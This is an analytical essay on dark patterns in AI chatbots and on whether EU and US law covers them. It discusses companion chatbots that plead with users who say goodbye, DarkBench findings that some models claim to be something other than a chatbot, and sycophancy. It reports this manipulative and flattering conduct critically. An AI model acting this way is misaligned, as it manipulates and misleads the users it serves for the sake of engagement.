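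The goodbye experiments give them some support. About 43% of the people who kept talking to Jessie did so politely, and one offered to come back after 8pm, even though Jessie had just described grabbing them by the arm. When Jessie only said goodbye, people left almost at once. The difference came from the reply, which a company can control. Older deceptive patterns also depend on something the user does, such as overlooking a pre-ticked box, but that doesn't make the box harmless.

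Companies have a good deal of control over emergent behaviour too. In Kran and colleagues' DarkBench test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that it was something other than a chatbot in 1% of its answers to the relevant prompts, compared with 76% for Mixtral 8x7B. Differences this large suggest that developers can reduce such behaviour. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about differences between platforms. DarkBench measured only the models' answers, however, so it can't establish Kran and colleagues' conclusion that some models are "explicitly designed" to favour their makers' products.

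So the concept doesn't require a designer who set out to trick people. Brignull had already dropped that requirement when he wrote about "profitable accidents". A chatbot's habit of urging users to stay when they say goodbye can become a profitable accident if the company sees that people stay longer and leaves it in place.

Sycophancy remains the hardest case because many people like it. Someone who enjoys a compliment isn't obviously doing anything against their will. Their position is different if they base a decision on the chatbot's praise without knowing that it would have praised almost any plan. This is hard to detect from one answer, which may just look kind, so Narwane and colleagues want audits to follow people's conversations over time instead of relying on screenshots.

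## Does the law on deceptive design cover AI interfaces?

Brignull told Boye's audience that deceptive patterns are a rational choice for businesses when the rules are weak and regulators seldom enforce them. Suppose a deceptive page earns a company €5 million, and the fine would be €50 million. The page is still worth the risk if the company thinks regulators have less than a one-in-ten chance of catching it. Bigger fines or better detection would change that calculation. Brignull's main legal worry about AI is that it makes deceptive patterns harder to detect.

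### What an investigator can see

Brignull ends Chapter 32, available on deceptive.design, with five levels of visibility. He adapted them from the three tiers ("visible", "darker" and "darkest") in Leiser and Santos (2024), *Dark Patterns, Enforcement, and the Emerging Digital Design Acquis*. He mentions screenshots, flow charts and source code as ways to investigate the first four levels, but doesn't explain what to collect from an AI system, so the last row of this table goes beyond his chapter.

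| Level | Example | What an investigator could collect |
|---|---|---|
| Self-evident | A button labelled "still leave cruelly" | A screenshot |
| Hidden on the page | A monthly price in small print under a free-trial button | Screenshots of each page and the customer's bill |
| Multistep logic | A questionnaire that leads people to different offers | Records of many attempts with different answers, drawn as a flow chart |
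| Complex algorithm | A shop that ranks products differently for each customer | The source code and the customer data it uses |
| AI | A companion chatbot that pleads with someone who is leaving | Transcripts of many goodbyes, plus the company's instructions to the model, training records and test results |

Leiser and Santos stress that their tiers measure how hard a pattern is to detect, not how much harm it does. A pre-ticked box can easily harm someone more than a sophisticated algorithm does.

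Brignull separates the last two levels by how predictable the system is. He says a traditional recommendation system always gives the same result for the same inputs, so the business can always account for it. An AI system can give different answers to the same input, so businesses "will struggle to account" for its behaviour.

The difference is less clear than he suggests. Many recommendation systems learn from clicks, so their results change over time. Some also randomise on purpose, as the persuasion-profiling method does when it draws a random value for each message. Much of an LLM's unpredictability comes from a similar step, in which software picks each word at random from a weighted list. A company can reduce that randomness or record it. Leiser and Santos make a more useful distinction, because they class machine learning in general as unpredictable, which groups many modern recommendation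 systems with chatbots.

Reproducing a result is also easier than explaining it. A company might reproduce a chatbot's plea word for word without knowing what in the training led to it.

A regulator can show a pattern without predicting each reply. PolyBuzz's chatbot, for example, gave manipulative replies to 59% of the 200 goodbyes in De Freitas and colleagues' test. With that many attempts, the true rate under those conditions was probably between 52% and 66%. Rare behaviour takes more attempts to detect. If a chatbot pleads after one goodbye in 100, an investigator needs about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

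Personalised behaviour is even harder to catch. A new test account won't reveal a plea that the chatbot makes only to people it has talked to for months, and the company may replace the model before a case ends. Regulators would then need the company's records.

### The laws Brignull relies on

Brignull thinks people underrate the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (UCPD), the EU's general law against unfair, misleading and aggressive treatment of consumers. In his book's chapter 27, "Legislation in the European Union", he compares it to an old man in a martial arts film who turns out to be the best fighter. The directive covers almost any decision a consumer makes before, during or after a purchase, and regulators don't have to prove that anyone meant to mislead.

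The UCPD also lists practices that are always illegal, such as falsely claiming that an offer is about to end. A regulator only has to show that the company used one of these practices. For anything else, the regulator has to argue in detail that the practice was unfair, misleading or aggressive towards an average consumer, which Brignull expects to be slow.

He also describes three narrower laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers designs that affect personal data, such as misleading requests for consent. In chapter 30, *Changes afoot in the European Union*, he says the Digital Markets Act bars the largest technology companies from using deceptive patterns to get around its other rules. The Digital Services Act (DSA) bans deceptive interfaces on online platforms. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess their own risks each year and pay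 for independent audits, in which the auditors get full access to internal data. Those audits could help identify deceptive patterns that screenshots would not reveal.

Brignull doesn't mention that the DSA's ban excludes practices the UCPD or the GDPR already covers, a limit that EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) points out. Since the UCPD covers so much, the DSA may add less than he hoped.

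Regulators have imposed large fines since he wrote. Beltrán (2026), in *Neutralising Deceptive Patterns*, lists a €345 million fine for TikTok under the GDPR, partly for making children's profiles public by default, and a €120 million fine for X under the DSA in December 2025, in a decision that cited dark patterns. But the Commission had not yet published the guidelines on specific dark patterns that the DSA allows it to issue.

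### A chatbot that pleads

Brignull has not applied these laws to chatbots, so the following analysis is not his. For example, a customer in the EU might say goodnight to a chatbot in a private chat on a companion app, and the chatbot might plead with them to stay.

The UCPD covers the company because it applies to any business that targets consumers in the EU, even one based elsewhere, according to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026). It is less obvious that the law covers the customer's decision to keep chatting, because it protects a "transactional decision", which sounds like a purchase. But the accepted interpretation has widened over the years to include continuing to use a service, according to Sibony, Esposito, Santos and colleagues in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (2026).

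The regulator would probably call the plea an aggressive practice, meaning one that significantly impairs a consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence. The academic paper *Addictive design as an unfair commercial practice* supports that approach, arguing that the UCPD already prohibits designs that hook users, either as undue influence or under its general test of fairness.

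The goodbye experiments would help the regulator show that pleading works. But even the most effective reply kept people for less than two minutes on average, and they could close the app whenever they liked. A court might well decide that this doesn't significantly impair an average consumer's freedom. Evidence that customers had become dependent on the chatbot would make a stronger case.

None of the practices the UCPD bans outright matches the chatbot's plea. The closest is telling consumers that the trader's job or livelihood is at risk unless they buy something. That is also an appeal to sympathy, but the chatbot has no livelihood, and its plea is for the customer's time rather than a sale. Still, the company couldn't defend itself by saying that the plea emerged unintentionally, because the UCPD doesn't require intent.

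The GDPR applies to what the customer types, but the chatbot isn't asking for data or consent when it pleads. A regulator would have a better case if the company used past conversations to choose the most effective plea. Spain's data protection authority takes a stricter view of addictive design in general. According to Beltrán, who works there, it argues that companies must formally assess the risks of processing data in this way, and that such processing would rarely be proportionate.

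The DSA's ban probably doesn't apply to this app. It covers online platforms, which store information for users and spread it to the public, but these conversations are private. An app that lets people publish chatbot characters for others to use might count as a platform, at least for that feature. The Digital Markets Act is even less likely to apply, because it covers only the largest companies and the plea doesn't undermine any of its other rules.

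### The AI Act

Brignull's chapters on EU law don't discuss the AI Act. Article 5 of the Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, or that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation. These bans have applied since February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have risked fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

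The companion app is within scope here, even though the conversation is private. To use the ban on manipulation, the regulator would have to prove that the technique seriously weakened the customer's ability to make an informed decision, led them to do something they otherwise wouldn't have done, and caused or was likely to cause significant harm. Another minute of conversation falls far short of significant harm, but severe emotional dependence might qualify.

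The word "purposefully" is also a problem when a model picks up a habit in training that nobody designed. The Act covers techniques that distort people's behaviour, whether by design or only in effect, and the company doesn't have to intend the harm. But a regulator would still have to argue that the habit is a purposeful technique. That would be easier if the company had noticed the habit and kept it because customers stayed longer.

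The law covers AI interfaces more clearly where children are involved. In its 2025 guidelines on Article 5, the Commission warns that human-like systems that simulate emotions can encourage unhealthy attachment in children.

A simpler rule in the Act requires companies to tell people they are talking to an AI unless it is obvious. A company could comply and still run a chatbot that pleads with people to stay.

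### Leiser's view

Leiser thinks current laws are inadequate for deception built into a system's architecture, meaning the code and data behind the screen. His main evidence is a review he wrote with Santos, which covers about 118 decisions by regulators up to January 2023. The practices they found were all visible or "darker", such as obstructive cookie settings and hidden costs. They conclude that the GDPR, the UCPD and the EU's ePrivacy rules deal well enough with these, but not with the "darkest" patterns. They want regulators to examine the whole system, not just its interface.

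Leiser seems to have become less optimistic about the law. In a 2021 paper with Mireille Caruana, he argued that consumer law could be a powerful weapon against dark patterns. According to the publisher's summary of his 2025 book, the GDPR, DSA and AI Act, among other laws, "fail to address deceptive design practices".

But a lack of cases is weak evidence of a gap in the law. Regulators may not have looked for hidden manipulation, or may have lacked the means to find it. Leiser and Santos also didn't try to collect every decision, and their review ended only two months after ChatGPT came out. The UCPD bans unfair commercial practices whether or not they appear on a screen, so it could cover hidden ones too, and the main obstacle seems to be proof. Leiser's argument is stronger against the DSA, whose ban covers only "online interfaces".

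### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed replacing the UCPD with a Digital Fairness Act, which would apply directly in every member state. Article 10 would ban interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, this would cover every business with an online interface, so it would apply to a companion app even if its conversations were private.

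The proposal would also settle some of the doubts about the pleading chatbot. It states that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision, and it widens the definition of a vulnerable consumer to include people in circumstances serious enough to impair their judgement. Recent bereavement might qualify, but ordinary loneliness might not.

The proposed Digital Fairness Act would expand the list of practices that are always illegal to 62, including ten dark patterns (Dolejš, *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*). One of the ten is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision, according to *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026). That ban could cover a chatbot that pleads again after a user's second and third goodbye, if a court treats its replies as part of the interface, but it probably wouldn't cover a single plea.

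Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) note in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that the proposed Digital Fairness Act and the planned KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Article 17 of the Digital Fairness Act covers features that encourage compulsive or excessive use, including certain interactions with AI. According to *欧盟拟向“成瘾设计”开刀* (2026), published on the Chinese financial site 东方财富网, a leaked draft included AI systems that simulate human relationships to prolong conversations.

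For such features, companies would mainly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered requiring the features to be off by default, but rejected the idea partly because it would disrupt business models. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, fears that companies will use the off switch to defend manipulation. This part of the proposal is ironic, because a plea that stays on until the customer finds the right setting is a form of preselection.

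The proposal is stricter about AI agents that buy things for people. Dolejš explains that customers would have to choose whether to approve every contract, only certain kinds or none, so the company couldn't preset that choice.

The Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover for widespread violations. But the European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text, and the rules would apply only a year after it enters into force. They are therefore unlikely to affect chatbots before 2028.

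### American law

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive practices by most businesses, so it could investigate the companion app. It doesn't have to prove intent. To show deception, it would need to identify a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices.

When a chatbot says it will be lonely, its company probably can't support that claim. But the goodbye experiments don't show that people stayed because they believed such claims, and the most effective reply relied on curiosity instead. The FTC would need better evidence that false beliefs affected what customers did.

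To show unfairness, the FTC would have to prove that a practice causes substantial harm, that people can't reasonably avoid the harm, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. The FTC can add up small harms to many people, but under its long-standing policy, emotional harm alone usually isn't enough. Customers can also avoid a chatbot's long goodbye by closing the app.

The FTC would have a much stronger case if the chatbot pleaded with someone trying to cancel a paid subscription. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires a simple way to stop recurring charges. In 2022 the phone company Vonage agreed to pay $100 million after the FTC accused it of charging people without consent and making cancellation difficult.

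The FTC's account of dark patterns also concentrates on money and privacy. According to the law student Manikandan, its 2022 report described designs that create false beliefs, hide important information, lead to unauthorised charges or manipulate privacy choices. The list does not include keeping someone talking, although a chatbot might do that by creating a false belief.

American authorities have begun to look at companion chatbots specifically. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and the company behind Character.AI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they check for harm. The orders were for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law. A California law in force since January 2026 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who mention suicide and to make clear that the chatbot is not human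 when people might otherwise be misled.

### Is the concern alarmist?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), an industry-backed think tank, thinks the FTC has exaggerated the problem. ITIF's *The FTC's Efforts to Label Practices "Dark Patterns"* (2023) calls "dark patterns" an "alarmist term" and the evidence of an unchecked problem "thin". It argues that the term is so vague critics can apply it to any design they dislike, and that regulators should simply enforce existing laws.

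ITIF's main examples are three FTC settlements from 2022. In one, the FTC accused the financial company Credit Karma of falsely telling people they were "pre-approved" for credit. ITIF points out that the false claim was illegal, but the A/B testing that showed it worked was not. This is a fair distinction that would apply equally to a chatbot. A company may legally test different goodbye messages, but testing doesn't excuse a misleading one.

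ITIF is less convincing about Epic Games, which agreed to pay $245 million over unintended purchases in Fortnite. ITIF says the legal complaint was about charging people without consent and penalising those who disputed charges, not about confusing buttons. But according to the FTC, the buttons led players to make purchases by accident, so the design was part of the reason Epic didn't have their consent.

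The evidence was also stronger than ITIF suggested. The 2019 survey by Mathur and others found dark patterns on roughly 11% of the shopping sites it covered, and it looked only at text. In a 2021 experiment that Leiser and Santos cite, Jamie Luguri and Lior Strahilevitz offered people a dubious data-protection plan. Mild dark patterns more than doubled the share who signed up, and aggressive ones nearly quadrupled it. Domínguez de Olazábal reports a more recent estimate by the Commission that its proposed rules could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year. That figure deserves more caution than the experiment because it includes the value of lost time and comes from the body proposing the rules.

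ITIF's complaint about vagueness is stronger when applied to AI. A regulator who counted urgent-looking red buttons as deceptive, as Chen and colleagues did, would have trouble telling deception from ordinary advertising.

Brignull replies in chapter 33 that research on deceptive patterns may be "not alarmist enough". He supports this with examples such as the Japanese vending machines and Amazon's pressure on warehouse workers. These are good reasons to worry about surveillance, but they don't show how much harm deceptive patterns do. The goodbye experiments are more relevant to chatbots, and they found a real but small effect after conversations of 15 minutes or less. They don't justify greater alarm on their own, but they are a good reason to test people who have used a companion app for months, since dependence is the harm most likely to matter under both the UCPD and the AI Act.
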